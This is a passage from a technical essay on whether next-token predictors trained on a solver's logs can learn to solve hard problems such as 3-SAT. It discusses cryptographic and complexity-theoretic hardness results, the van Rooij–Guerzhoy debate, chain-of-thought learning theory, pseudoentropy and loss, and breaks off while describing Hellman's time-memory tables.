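The log contains enough information to find the function. With a 128-bit key, there are 2^128 possible functions. A function that is wrong on more than 1 per cent of inputs matches m random examples with probability below 0.99^m. After about 10,200 examples, the chance that any such function still fits them all is less than one in a million. A learner with unlimited time could try every key and keep one that fits.

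In the late 1980s, Michael Kearns and Valiant extended this kind of result to much simpler functions, assuming that factoring or a related problem is hard. Their examples include logical formulas and finite automata, which read an input one symbol at a time and need only a table lookup for each.

Taking cube roots shows how the argument works. Suppose a solver knows the two prime factors of a number N and must find cube roots modulo N. If N is 55, it can use the factors 5 and 11 to work out that raising a number to the 27th power undoes cubing modulo 55. Given 13, it prints 7, because 7³ is 343, which leaves a remainder of 13 when divided by 55.

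Someone who doesn't know the factors can write the record `13 => 7` by choosing 7 first and cubing it. An outsider could therefore have produced everything in the solver's log. If a learner could turn such a log into a program for cube roots, anyone could make a log and use the learner to find cube roots modulo N. No published method does this efficiently when N has many hundreds of digits and its factors are unknown.

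Other hardness results apply only when the learner's hypothesis must have a particular form. One example is learning rules such as "at least three of these inputs are on", where the learner has to find out which inputs count. Blanc and colleagues recall that finding a rule of exactly this form is hard if NP has no efficient randomised algorithms. But a learner that may give each input any weight can efficiently find a rule that predicts well. A neural network doesn't have to represent a function the way the solver does, so the relevant results are those that allow any efficient hypothesis, such as Kearns and Valiant's.

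### Random formulas and NP-hardness

In 2014 Amit Daniely, Nati Linial and Shai Shalev-Shwartz based proofs that learning is hard on average-case assumptions instead of cryptographic ones. Roughly, they turned each constraint of a random satisfiability problem into a labelled example, and each assignment into a function that could have produced the labels. If an assignment satisfies all the constraints, its function fits every label. If the constraints are random, so are the labels, and no learner can predict new ones better than chance. A learner that beat chance on satisfiable problems could therefore distinguish them from random ones, a task the researchers assumed to be hard.

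Other researchers later refuted the general form of that assumption. Daniely and Shalev-Shwartz then showed that one simple class of formulas is hard to learn if a narrower assumption about random k-SAT holds. Random k-SAT is like random 3-SAT but with k entries in each clause.

Assuming only that NP-complete problems are hard in the worst case would be better still, but Benny Applebaum, Boaz Barak and David Xiao found a barrier to this in 2008, as Blanc and colleagues report. If certain standard kinds of reduction could show that learning some class of efficiently computable functions is NP-hard, the polynomial hierarchy would collapse. It would also collapse if 3-SAT had a non-adaptive random self-reduction.

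Blanc and colleagues get around the barrier by limiting the number of examples. They choose a formula, take its first satisfying assignment in numerical order (011 for the formula in the solver's log), and encode that assignment with an error-correcting code. Given a formula and a position i, the unknown function prints digit i of the encoded assignment if the formula is the chosen one, and 0 otherwise. From one useful example, the learner can identify the chosen formula, but it would then have to solve that formula to predict the other digits. With enough examples, in proportion to the number of variables, the learner can read off most of the digits without any search.

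They prove that if NP has no efficient randomised algorithms, no efficient learner can succeed with any fixed number of examples, although a few would be enough with unlimited computation. (Their sharpest bounds assume a version of the exponential time hypothesis, so those bounds are left unproven if the disproof of October 2026 is correct.) In this construction, the answer is hard to compute from the formula but easy to learn from enough examples, because the examples contain it. With pseudorandom functions, more examples don't help an efficient learner.

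### A claimed proof about human behaviour

The best-known recent attempt to apply such theorems to AI is about imitating people rather than solvers. In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024), van Rooij, Guest and colleagues claim to have proved that learning human-like behaviour from data is intractable. They imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who can draw as many samples as she likes from a distribution D. Each sample pairs a situation with something a person might do in it.

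In the AI-by-Learning problem, situations are strings of n binary digits and behaviours are shorter strings. In each situation, a fixed number of the possible behaviours count as human-like. Dr Ingenia is given a size limit K and must find a program of at most K bits whose behaviour is human-like more often than a random choice would be. If 16 of 1,024 possible behaviours are human-like in each situation, a random choice succeeds one time in 64. The program's success rate must exceed that by at least 1/n^d, for some fixed d, and her method needs to find such a program only with a similarly small probability.

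The proof starts from a problem they call Perfect-vs-Chance. It supplies samples of n-digit strings, each with a label of 0 or 1, a size limit k, and a promise that one of two cases holds:

- some efficient program of at most k bits always predicts the label;
- no program of at most k bits is right more than very slightly over half the time.

The permitted excess over one half is 1 divided by 2 to the power n^(1−δ), where δ is any constant between 0 and 1. With n = 10,000 digits and δ = 1/2, the excess is 1/2^100. Telling the cases apart means finding out whether a short program fits the samples, which Hirahara proved in 2022 is NP-hard, even though the cases look very different.

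Now suppose that an efficient method M solved AI-by-Learning. It would also settle Perfect-vs-Chance:

1. Treat the strings as situations and the labels as behaviours, and set K equal to k.
2. Run M many times, so that it produces many candidate programs.
3. Test each candidate on fresh samples.
4. If the best one clearly beats 50 per cent, answer "perfect". Otherwise, answer "chance".

If a perfect program exists, each run of M has some probability of finding one that beats chance. Even if that probability is 1 per cent, the chance that 1,000 runs all fail is about 1 in 23,000. If no short program beats chance, M can't find one. So an efficient M would give an efficient randomised algorithm for every problem in NP.

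van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI system built in the next few decades will be at best a "decoy", which fails to capture human behaviour even approximately. They stress how much they grant the engineer: clean and unbiased data, any present or future training method, a very low standard of success, and a guarantee that a suitable program exists. Real engineers, they argue, face a harder problem.

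### Guerzhoy's reply

Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, objects that the proof uses no facts about people. The proof lets D be any distribution that a polynomial-time program can sample. Applied to the labels of photographs in ImageNet, a standard image collection, instead of human behaviour, the same steps would "prove" that nobody can learn to classify those photographs, but neural networks learned to do so in 2012. He also points out that the proof would apply to deciding whether an image's average brightness is below 128 on a scale from 0 to 255, which is trivial to learn.

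He attributes the error to D having two meanings. When van Rooij and colleagues introduce AI-by-Learning, D is the distribution of human behaviour, but in the reduction, M has to work on whatever distribution Perfect-vs-Chance supplies. A method could succeed on human data and fail on those distributions, in which case the reduction wouldn't work. If M must succeed on every distribution, the proof is valid, but it shows only that some efficiently computable functions can't be learned from examples, which theorists have known since Valiant's work.

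An instance of AI-by-Learning is a whole distribution, so the dispute involves the same distinction as that between 3-SAT in general and the timetabling office's formulas. Guerzhoy also makes this comparison, citing formulas with only two entries per clause, which are easy to solve.

He considers several ways to repair the proof. A reduction to human behaviour would need a mathematical definition of that behaviour, which nobody has. One could argue instead that people can carry out any algorithm, including ones that can't be learned from their outputs. But human working memory is small, so people often use pen and paper. Learning may become easier if the data include what they write down, but without those notes the problem may become artificial, like predicting a message encrypted with a secret list of random digits. A proof would also have to deal with inductive bias, the tendency of a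 learning method to find some patterns more easily than others. For example, the networks that first did well on ImageNet had a structure suited to images.

The low standard of success is another obstacle to any such repair. If half of all situations were impossible to learn, a program that matched people in the other half would still do far better than chance. A program can also pass while ignoring the situation. Suppose people answer "yes" in 5 per cent of situations. A program that always outputs "yes" is then right at least 5 per cent of the time, against about 1.6 per cent for a random choice, and an engineer could find it by counting behaviours in the sample. In the hard cases of Perfect-vs-Chance, the two labels must be almost equally common, or always guessing the more common one would beat chance. Real human behaviour includes many common responses, so learning it to this standard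 is easy, though the resulting program needn't resemble a person.

The theorem also depends on the size limit, because in the "chance" case only programs of at most k bits have to fail. If M could return a longer program, that program might beat chance, and the test would wrongly output "perfect". The theorem therefore doesn't cover a method that can use a network much larger than the smallest program that would work.

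### The authors' defence

van Rooij and colleagues expected readers to object that existing systems already seem human-like. They reply that the likeness disappears under rigorous tests, and that the field presents "better than the state of the art" as if it meant "accurate". They also reject the idea of modelling human abilities one at a time. If engineers could efficiently build the parts and put them together, they would have solved a problem that the theorem calls intractable. Both replies assume that the theorem applies to human behaviour, which is the step that Guerzhoy disputes.

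Their claim about favourable conditions doesn't supply that step either. Clean data and a low standard make the engineer's task easier, but the engineer also has to succeed on every samplable distribution, which makes it harder. Guerzhoy concludes that the theorem does not give a lower bound on the difficulty of the real task.

van Rooij and Guest restated their position in 2026, in *Combining Psychology With Artificial Intelligence: What Could Possibly Go Wrong?*, an article in Current Directions in Psychological Science. Radboud University's *Psychologists shouldn't replace thinking with AI* summarises it as a warning against using AI systems to replace human thinking in research. van Rooij also told Radboud University that good science is slow and that researchers can't treat AI as a cheat code. This may be good advice about research, but it doesn't depend on the 2024 theorem and doesn't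 connect human behaviour to Perfect-vs-Chance.

Guerzhoy's main objection is correct. The theorem limits methods that must work for every samplable distribution, but it doesn't settle whether a method can learn from human data. Goldberg and colleagues also consider restricted learning problems more likely to have efficient algorithms than fully general ones. Guerzhoy doesn't show, or claim to show, that human-like behaviour can be learned. If we replaced the people in AI-by-Learning with a 3-SAT solver, the proof would have the same gap, because the solver's log also comes from one particular distribution.

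### Learning each step from a trace

Guerzhoy's remark about pen and paper has a counterpart in learning theory. Malach (2023), in *Auto-Regressive Next-Token Predictors are Universal Learners*, explains that a learner that sees only questions and answers has to discover the intermediate steps itself. When a learner trains on a trace, each intermediate token is both a label to predict from the tokens before it and an input for predicting the tokens after it.

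His theorems cover even linear predictors, which multiply each input by a fixed weight, add up the results and choose the token with the highest total. When the token is a binary digit, this amounts to comparing a total with a threshold. A linear predictor cannot compute in one step whether exactly one of two digits p and q is 1, but it can if it first generates an intermediate digit r.

| p | q | r: is p + q at least 2? | Answer: is p + q − 2r at least 1? |
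|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

More generally, Malach proves that a linear next-token predictor can learn to approximate any function that an ordinary computer can compute efficiently, given a suitable set of traces for that function. The learning part of the proof treats a trace of T tokens as T separate problems, one for each position. If a learner gets each token wrong with probability at most ε/T, the chance of any error in the trace is at most ε.

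The same reasoning applies to a pseudorandom function. Suppose the function takes 128 binary digits as input and runs on a circuit of 1,000 gates with the key built in, and each trace records every gate's output. Each gate combines at most two earlier digits. To learn a gate, a program can try every pair of earlier digits with each of the 16 possible rules for combining two digits, and keep a combination that fits all the traces. There are at most about 10 million combinations to try per gate. About 3.7 million traces are enough to bring the chance of any error in a new trace below 1 per cent, except with a probability of less than one in a million. From the final outputs alone, no efficient learner could do noticeably better than guessing. Learning from traces doesn't contradict the definition of a pseudorandom function, which lets an attacker see only the final outputs.

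In training, the predictor reads the solver's correct steps, but in use it reads the steps it has printed itself. Malach's standard of success accounts for this difference by counting a trace as wrong if any token in it is wrong. A predictor that would make no mistakes when reading the correct steps prints a correct first step, then reads that step and prints a correct second one, and so on to the end. High accuracy per token is a weaker guarantee, because small chances of error add up over a long trace.

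Malach's general theorem allows a different function at each position, so the number of traces it requires grows with their length. *A Theory of Learning with Autoregressive Chain of Thought* (Joshi, Vardi and colleagues, 2025) assumes that one fixed function produces every token, much as a language model uses the same network at every step. It shows that the number of traces needed then doesn't have to depend on their length.

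A counting argument shows why this is possible. If the function is one of 2^10,000 candidates, about 690,000 traces are enough to rule out every candidate that gets more than 1 per cent of traces wrong, however long the traces are. Finding a remaining candidate could still take too long, but Joshi and colleagues also give a class of functions that can express general computations and can be learned efficiently from traces. *Optimal Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought Learning via Bagging* (2026) uses the same framework to study whether learning long traces takes more examples than learning a single token.

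These guarantees depend on what the log records. Each step must be small enough to learn on its own, and some function in the learner's class must predict every token exactly. A solver that makes unrecorded random choices violates the second condition. The guarantees also require new instances to come from the same distribution as the training data. The trace in the running example (a = 0, b = 0, contradiction, b = 1, c = 1) leaves out how the solver simplified the clauses and found the contradiction. A finer trace would record what happened to each clause, but it would use many more tokens.

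Malach calls the number of intermediate tokens a task needs its "length complexity", and warns that long traces can be impractical to collect. More powerful predictors can sometimes need fewer tokens. To learn whether a hidden selection of n digits contains an odd number of 1s, earlier work used a number of intermediate tokens proportional to n, while Malach's method needs only on the order of log n.

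If a solver searches exponentially many assignments, its complete trace is exponentially long. Recording the trace can make each step easy to learn, but a predictor that reproduces it takes as many steps as the solver did.

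## What the training loss rewards and what it forgives

If a solver's log contains only answers, a predictor has to guess on any formula whose answer it can't work out. The effect of those guesses on its average loss depends on how common such formulas are, how long their answers are and how confidently it guesses.

### A hard minority of records

Suppose one record in 1,000 contains a hard formula, and every answer in the log is 100 binary digits long. A predictor solves all the easy formulas and gives even odds to each digit of the hard answers. Its loss is 100 bits on each hard record and zero on the others, so its average loss is 0.1 bits per record. Yet its chance of printing a given hard answer correctly is 1 in 2^100.

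Learning to solve the hard formulas could therefore save at most 0.1 bits per record. A small improvement on the easy formulas can save more. If training raises the probability a network gives to one digit of each easy answer from 0.9 to 0.97, the average loss falls by about 0.108 bits. This comparison quantifies Kulveit's remark about cognitive economy. If the hard formulas had yes-or-no answers, solving them all would save only 0.001 bits per record.

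The failure is also easy to miss in testing, because a random sample of 1,000 records contains no hard ones 37 per cent of the time.

More generally, suppose a predictor's overall error rate is e and hard records make up a share p of the log. The errors could be concentrated on the hard records, so the error rate there can be as high as e/p, or 100 per cent if e is at least p. A predictor that is right on 99.5 per cent of the log could be wrong on half of the hard records if they make up 1 per cent of it, or on all of them if they make up 0.5 per cent. If hard records make up one in 1,000, guaranteeing an error rate of at most 1 per cent on them requires an overall error rate of at most 1 in 100,000.

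The same bound holds for excess loss, because the expected excess loss on an instance is never negative and so can't offset excess on other instances. If the average excess is 0.1 bits, the excess on one record in 1,000 can be as high as 100 bits, which is what the predictor in the example loses by giving even odds.

A random self-reduction gets around this bound for problems such as the permanent, but 3-SAT probably has no such reduction of the usual kinds.

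### Even odds and confident guesses

Log loss penalises confident errors heavily. Suppose a predictor can work out only that a binary digit has a 60 per cent chance of being 1. It minimises its expected loss, at 0.97 bits, by giving 1 a probability of 0.6. If it gives 1 a probability of 0.99 instead, it loses 6.6 bits whenever the digit is 0, and its expected loss rises to 2.67 bits. That is worse than the 1 bit it would lose by ignoring its information and giving even odds.

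Exact-match accuracy, the share of records on which the predictor prints the solver's complete answer, doesn't measure this difference. If the predictor always prints the most likely digit, it prints 1 whether it gave 1 a probability of 0.6 or 0.99.

The table compares three predictors on the log in which one record in 1,000 is hard. Each prints the most likely digit at every step.

| Predictor | Average loss per record | Exact matches, all records | Exact matches, hard records |
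|---|---|---|---|
| Certain on easy records, even odds on hard ones | 0.100 bits | 99.9% | almost none |
| Certain on easy records, random guesses with a probability of 0.99 per digit on hard ones | 0.333 bits | 99.9% | almost none |
| Gives every correct digit a probability of 0.999 on all records | 0.144 bits | 100% | all |

The two predictors that fail on the hard records have the same accuracy, but the overconfident one has more than three times the loss. The predictor that gives even odds on the hard records also has a lower log loss than the one that solves every record, because slight uncertainty about every digit adds more to the loss than complete uncertainty about one record in 1,000. A lower loss therefore doesn't always mean that a predictor solves more instances.

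### Data that look more random than they are

The lowest possible average loss is the entropy of the data, which measures their real uncertainty in bits. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit per toss. A predictor that always gives heads a probability of 0.9 loses 1.74 bits per toss on average, so its excess loss, the amount above the entropy, is 0.74 bits. If a solver makes no random choices, the formula determines the answer, so the answer adds no entropy and all of the predictor's loss on it is excess loss.

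The lowest excess loss an efficient predictor can reach depends on the data's pseudoentropy, which measures how unpredictable the data look to an observer with limited computation. *Complexity-Theoretic Implications of Multicalibration* (2023) recounts that Håstad, Impagliazzo, Levin and Luby introduced pseudoentropy to prove that pseudorandom generators exist exactly when one-way functions do.

The pseudoentropy of a log's answers is the highest entropy of any answers that no efficient test can distinguish from them, given the same questions. The pseudoentropy gap is the pseudoentropy minus the true entropy. For example, suppose a log contains yes-or-no questions, 60 per cent of them easy. On the other 40 per cent, no efficient program can distinguish the solver's answers from coin tosses. If we replace those answers with real coin tosses, no efficient test can distinguish the altered log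 from the original. Given the questions, the altered answers have an average entropy of 0.4 bits per record and the original answers have none. The original answers therefore have a pseudoentropy of at least 0.4 bits per record.

Salil Vadhan and Colin Jia Zheng proved in 2012 that this gap determines the lowest excess loss an efficient predictor can reach. *Generalized and Unified Equivalences between Hardness and Pseudoentropy* (Hu and Vadhan, 2025) restates the theorem for answers of at most a fixed multiple of log n bits, where n is the length of the question. For any k, the pseudoentropy gap is at least k bits exactly when every efficient predictor has excess loss of at least k bits, apart from terms that shrink faster than one over any polynomial. An efficient predictor can therefore reach small excess loss if and only if the data don't look noticeably more random than they are.

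One half of the proof uses the loss as a test to tell the two logs apart. Suppose an efficient predictor averaged only 0.3 bits of loss per record on the original log. No predictor can average less than 0.4 bits on the altered log, because the coin tosses contain that much entropy. Comparing the predictor's average loss on a large sample of each log would therefore tell them apart, which contradicts the assumption that no efficient test can.

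Vadhan and Zheng also proved a version for exact guesses. Efficient programs guess the answer with probability at most 2^(−k) exactly when the answers are indistinguishable from others that even unlimited computation couldn't guess more often than that (again apart from negligible terms). In the example, the best efficient program is right 80 per cent of the time, because it answers the easy questions correctly and guesses half of the rest correctly. Hu and Vadhan point out that this version doesn't separate hardness from real randomness. If a solver really tossed a coin on 40 per cent of the questions, the best accuracy would still be 80 per cent, but a predictor could reach an excess loss of zero.

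### From short answers to long ones

For long answers, theorists apply the theorem to one token at a time and add up the gaps. Each test then receives only the beginning of a record and one candidate for the next token. This restriction matters for records such as a product followed by its prime factors. A test that reads the whole record can multiply the primes and reject a false record, so complete records don't look more random than they are, but a test that reads only the product and the first few digits of a prime can't make this check. Near the end of the record, a test can try every possible value for the last few digits, so those digits don't look random even to an efficient observer.

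As Arnon and colleagues note, better training can't remove the limit that this token-by-token version sets.

*Unifying computational entropies via Kullback-Leibler divergence* (2019) gives a more general form of this link between a predictor's excess loss and its chance of inverting a function. If no program of a given size inverts a function with probability above ε, no predictor of about that size can have an excess loss below log₂(1/ε) bits. For instance, if no feasible program can factor more than one product in a billion, every feasible predictor has an excess loss of at least about 30 bits per line.

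The pseudoentropy theorem makes premise 2, that Q is hard, precise for a particular log, but it measures hardness as an average over that log. If one record in 1,000 is hard and has a 100-digit answer, the gap on the answers is at most 0.1 bits per record. The theorem may then guarantee that no efficient predictor gets much below a loss of 0.1 bits, but a developer may be quite satisfied with that loss.

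### Excess loss that grows with length

On other data, the gap is large. In *Language Modeling is Monotone Compression*, Mazor, Morgan and Pass (2026) consider a source that picks a random seed of n binary digits, stretches it to 2n digits with a pseudorandom generator, and prints the long string followed by the seed. The record has 3n digits but only n bits of entropy, because the seed determines everything else. They proved that if one-way functions exist, every efficient predictor has an excess loss of at least (1 − ε)n bits, for any fixed ε above zero and large enough n. If a seed of 1,000 digits is large enough, an efficient predictor's total loss would be at least nearly 2,000 bits on a record with 1,000 bits of entropy.

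To see why, suppose a predictor's excess loss were only n/2 bits. The long string has at most n bits of entropy, so the predictor's average loss on it would be at most 1.5n bits, compared with 2n bits for even odds. The average could be that low only if about a quarter or more of the generator's strings got more than eight times the probability that even odds would give them. At most one in eight strings of real coin tosses can get that much, because the probabilities of all the strings add up to 1. Checking whether a string exceeds this threshold would therefore distinguish the generator's output from coin tosses, which no efficient test can do.

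In this proof, the linear excess loss comes entirely from the long string, which corresponds to the question in a solver's log. If training scored only the seed, the proof would not give a linear bound. A pseudorandom generator can copy most of its seed into its output and still pass every efficient test, and a predictor could then read most of the seed directly from that output. For the seed alone, the excess loss is guaranteed in general only to grow faster than any multiple of log n.

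Mazor and colleagues use this source to separate prediction from compression, which people sometimes treat as equivalent. A good predictor can be turned into a good compression program, which gives likely texts short codes, but a good compression program can't always be turned into a good predictor. A program can compress the list of products and primes very well by storing only the primes and multiplying them to recover each line. This requires no factoring, so the program doesn't help predict the primes from the product.

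They proved that the reverse does work if compression is monotone, meaning the codes keep the alphabetical order of the texts. An efficient predictor with an excess loss of δ bits gives an efficient monotone compressor whose codes are on average at most δ + 2 bits longer than the entropy. Conversely, a monotone compressor within δ bits of the entropy gives a predictor with an excess loss of at most δ. Texts with the same beginning are next to each other in alphabetical order, and a monotone compressor keeps them together, so a program can find both ends of the group by repeated halving and calculate each next token's probability from the sizes of the groups.

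Storing only the primes does not preserve this order. The product 2021 comes before 2813, but their smaller prime factors are 43 and 29, so the stored versions are in the opposite order. If one-way functions exist, a solver's log can therefore be quickly compressed to a very short form and quickly unpacked, even though no efficient predictor gets near the lowest loss.

### Cheap stand-ins for expensive solvers

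Other theorems weaken premise 4, that the predictor needs about as much computation as the solver. In 2009 Luca Trevisan, Madhur Tulsiani and Salil Vadhan proved that any yes-or-no function, however hard to compute, has an easily computed stand-in that a fixed class of tests can't distinguish from it. Dimitar Jetchev and Krzysztof Pietrzak extended this to longer answers in 2014. The stand-in is a randomised program that receives a question and prints an answer. Each test reads a question and an answer and outputs 0 or 1. The theorem guarantees that, averaged over the questions, each test outputs 1 about as often on the solver's answers as on the stand-in's.

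Hu and Vadhan give the cost for a strengthened version. If the tests have at most T gates, the allowed difference in probability is ε, and answers are ℓ bits long, the stand-in's size is on the order of

Tℓ/ε² + 2^ℓ × (a polynomial in 1/ε and ℓ).

The solver's running time doesn't appear in this formula. The formula would be the same if the solver spent a year on each question, or if no program could compute the function.

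Such a stand-in can start by giving even odds to every possible answer. Whenever a test can distinguish it from the solver, we build that test into the stand-in and shift probability away from the answers the test flags. Each shift lowers the loss by an amount on the order of ε². The loss starts at only ℓ bits, so the process must stop after roughly ℓ/ε² shifts. For yes-or-no answers and a permitted difference of 0.01, that is about 10,000 shifts, each adding a test of up to T gates. Halving the permitted difference quadruples the number of shifts.

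If the tests for 3-SAT use only a formula's ratio of clauses to variables, a table of the share of satisfiable formulas at each ratio could replace the solver. At a ratio where half of the formulas are satisfiable, the table's output would be a random "yes" half of the time, and none of these tests could distinguish its outputs from the solver's answers.

This stand-in doesn't solve the problem, and its loss at that ratio is one bit per answer. Passing the tests is therefore a much weaker achievement than having a low loss. In the log where 40 per cent of the answers look like coin tosses, a stand-in that tosses coins for those answers passes every efficient test but has an excess loss of 0.4 bits per record.

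Hu and Vadhan's version connects the two by also giving the tests the probabilities that the stand-in assigns to each possible answer. One test can then calculate the stand-in's loss, so this loss must be nearly the same on the solver's answers as on the stand-in's own. The stand-in's average loss on its own answers is the entropy of those answers. Its average loss on the solver's answers is therefore about equal to the entropy of answers that no test in the class can distinguish from the solver's. This supplies the other half of the Vadhan-Zheng theorem by showing that an efficient predictor can reach the loss that the pseudoentropy gap allows. The stand-in also guesses exact answers about as well as any smaller program does.

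### When a test can check the answer

Suppose the solver prints a satisfying assignment and every formula in the log has one. A small test can check the assignment and output 1 if it is valid. The solver always passes, so a stand-in must pass with probability at least 1 − ε, which means finding satisfying assignments for all but a small share of the log. If these formulas are hard on average, no efficient stand-in can do this.

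This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the stand-in's size includes the factor 2^ℓ. For an assignment of 100 variables, that factor is about 1.3 × 10^30, so the stand-in can be large enough to search exhaustively. The theorem gives a small stand-in only if the answers are short, and an answer of one or two bits is usually too short to contain a proof that it is correct. The answer "none" can't be checked this way either, so a stand-in that guesses it may go undetected.

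Building a separate one-bit stand-in for each digit would replace the factor 2^ℓ with another exponential factor. Each stand-in would be small on its own, and no small test given the formula, the solver's earlier digits and one new digit could tell it from the solver. But the stand-ins have to run one after another, so each one after the first receives digits produced by other stand-ins instead of the solver's. To prove that the complete answer still passes, we would have to treat all the later stand-ins as part of the test applied to an earlier one. Each stand-in is larger than the tests it can pass by a factor of roughly 1/ε², and the stand-in before it has to pass tests of that larger size, so the sizes grow exponentially with the number of digits.

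Even a test that can check answers may miss failures on hard formulas if those formulas are rare. If one formula in 1,000 is hard and the permitted difference, ε, is 1 in 100, a stand-in can fail on every hard formula and still satisfy the theorem. Running the check only on hard formulas wouldn't help, because the theorem measures the difference over the whole log. Limiting failures to 10 per cent of the hard formulas would require an ε of 1 in 10,000, which makes 1/ε² equal to 100 million.

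### Minimising the loss is enough to pass the tests

To construct a stand-in, somebody has to find each test and build it in. Training a predictor involves no such search, but *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* (Cao and Vempala, 2025) proves that minimising the next-token loss can have the same result for recurrent networks. The tests are also recurrent networks, of limited size and running time, and each takes as input the beginning of a text and the next k tokens. The theorem guarantees that no such test can distinguish the predictor's continuations from the real ones by more than ε on average.

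The developer trains a network of one size and then a slightly larger one. If the larger network reduces the loss per token by less than a set threshold, the developer keeps the smaller network; otherwise, they try the next size. For continuations of 100 tokens and a permitted difference of 0.1, the threshold is about 0.00004 bits. With two possible tokens, predicting at even odds gives a loss of 1 bit per token, so the loss can drop by that much at most about 28,000 times. Cao and Vempala choose the starting size at random from a range ten times as long, so the developer can stop after the first comparison with a probability of at least 90 per cent.

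The proof shows that any test that can distinguish the predictor's continuations from real ones can be used to improve the predictor. Suppose a test outputs 1 more often on the predictor's continuations than on real ones, by a margin α. A slightly larger network could contain both the predictor and the test, and multiply the probability of every continuation on which the test outputs 1 by e^(−α) before rescaling the probabilities to add up to 1. This would lower the loss per token by at least α²/4k. If the best network of the larger size has barely lower loss than the predictor, no such test can exist, so the developer can rule out these tests without knowing what they are.

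This seems to support much of premise 3, the step from a low loss to the solver's answers. Cao and Vempala mention a test of whether an assignment satisfies a formula. By their theorem, a polynomial-size network that minimises its loss would have to pass this test almost as often as the solver does, even on formulas that are hard to solve.

The network's size is polynomial, but its running time isn't. To rescale the probabilities, it goes through every possible continuation of k tokens, reusing the same nodes each time. If k is 100 and the tokens are binary digits, a single correction involves 2^100 continuations, and further corrections multiply the running time again. Cao and Vempala write that exponential time appears inevitable for some hard data, such as random numbers followed by their prime factors. They expect that for suitably structured data, a network could use a faster method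 than full enumeration.

The theorem also assumes that training finds the network with the lowest loss among all networks within the given limits on size and running time. Ordinary training doesn't guarantee this. Cao and Vempala leave open how many training examples the procedure would need.

The difference that the theorem permits, ε, is also an average, over every position in every text. Suppose each text is one solver record of 5,000 tokens, the last 100 tokens are the answer, and the tests read 100 tokens ahead. A check of the complete answer can then apply at no more than 100 of the 5,000 positions, so a predictor that failed it on every record would show a difference of at most 0.02. A predictor that failed it only on the one record in 1,000 that is hard would show a difference of at most 0.00002. The theorem rules out this second predictor only if ε is smaller than that difference.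 The bound on the network's size grows with 1/ε⁴, which would then be more than 6 × 10^18.

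## How much computation the predictor needs, and of what kind

Premise 4 is that a predictor needs about as much computation as the solver it imitates. Three quantities matter here: the solver's running time on one instance, the predictor's computation for one answer, and the computation used in training, which happens once.

Suppose a solver spends ten minutes on each formula at a billion steps a second, and each record in its log is 5,000 tokens long. A network with a billion weights does about two billion arithmetic operations per token, because it does one multiplication and one addition for each weight. Training takes roughly three times as many operations per token, because it also computes how to adjust each weight.

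| Budget | Operations |
|---|---|
| Solver, one formula | 6 × 10^11 |
| Predictor, one record | 10^13 |
| Training on two million records | 6 × 10^19 |

In this example the predictor does about 17 times as many operations per record as the solver, and training takes 50 times the computation that produced the whole log. But the predictor processes all the tokens of a formula in parallel, so with 100 layers it does only a few hundred operations in sequence before it outputs the first token of its answer.

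A solver that has printed an answer must have halted, so the predictor needs at most the computation it takes to rerun the solver. Premise 4 is therefore a claim that much less computation would not be enough.

### Solvers with no shortcut

In some programs, nearly all of the steps are unnecessary. A program that adds the whole numbers from 1 to a billion one by one takes a billion steps, but the formula n(n + 1)/2 gives the same answer in three.

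The time hierarchy theorem, which Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns proved in 1965, shows that not every program has such a shortcut. For example, programs can solve some yes-or-no problems in about n³ steps but not in n² steps. The theorem doesn't depend on P ≠ NP or any other unproven assumption.

Some yes-or-no problems can be solved in about n³ steps but not in n², where n is the length of the input. To prove this, we write a program D that reads the text of another program, runs that program with its own text as input for up to about n³ steps, and prints the opposite answer. If the other program hasn't finished by then, D prints "no". If a program always finishes within n² steps, we can pad its text with comments until D has time to run it to the end and print the opposite answer. So every program that takes n² steps gives a different answer from D on at least one input.

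This shows that no predictor, however clever, can always find a shortcut. But the theorem guarantees only that a faster program gives wrong answers on contrived inputs, such as its own padded text. It also doesn't show that a timetabling program resembles D, and premise 4 requires a lower bound for the particular solver that produced the log.

### Weights as stored advice

The theorem also assumes a single program of fixed length for inputs of every size. A developer can instead train a larger network for longer formulas, and use far more computation to train it than the network uses to produce any one answer.

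Theorists call information prepared in this way advice. It may depend on the length of the instance but not on the instance itself. P/poly is the class of decision problems that a polynomial-time program can solve with advice of polynomial length. Equivalently, these are the problems that have a polynomial-size circuit for each input length. The circuits for different lengths can be unrelated, and there may be no practical way to find them.

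Advice can even make it possible to solve a problem that no program can solve without it. *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2022) gives the example of numbering all possible programs and asking whether program n ever halts. If the input is n written as a row of n ones, there is only one input of each length, so one bit of advice per length is enough.

For solvers that run in polynomial time, theorists know very little about how far advice could reduce the computation needed. They haven't ruled out that every problem in P has circuits whose size is a fixed multiple of the input length n.

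The evidence that advice has limits is stronger for 3-SAT. In 1980 Richard Karp and Richard Lipton showed that if NP-complete problems are in P/poly, the polynomial hierarchy collapses to its second level. Suppose the timetabling office asks, "Whichever half of the rooms close, is there still a valid timetable?" This question has the form "for every ... there is". If small circuits could find timetables, the office could instead ask, "Is there a small circuit that finds a valid timetable for every such set of closures?", which has the form "there is ... for every". A faulty circuit couldn't cause a false "yes", because anyone can check the timetables it produces. Swapping the order this way makes all the higher levels of the hierarchy collapse to the second.

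Unless the polynomial hierarchy collapses, no series of polynomial-size networks can correctly decide every 3-SAT formula as the formulas grow, even with unlimited computation to choose the weights. This is a worst-case result, and it doesn't apply to any fixed formula size.

### Hellman's tables

For a fixed problem size, stored information can greatly reduce computation. In 1980 the cryptographer Martin Hellman described a way to do one long computation in advance and then use the stored results to invert a function much faster.

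Suppose a solver recovers 40-bit secret keys. It receives the encrypted form of a fixed message and tries every key until one fits. There are N = 2^40 keys, or about 1.1 trillion, so the search takes up to 18 minutes at a billion keys a second. A full table of keys would give the answer at once but would need about 5.5 terabytes of storage.

Hellman's method lies between the two. Let f be the function that encrypts the message with a given key and cuts the result to 40 digits, so that the output can serve as another key. The preparation goes as follows:

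1. Pick a random key and apply f 10,321 times, using each output as the next key. Store only the first and last keys of this chain.
2. Build 10,321 chains to make a table.
3. Build 10,321 tables, each with a slightly different version of f, for example one that shuffles the output digits in its own way.

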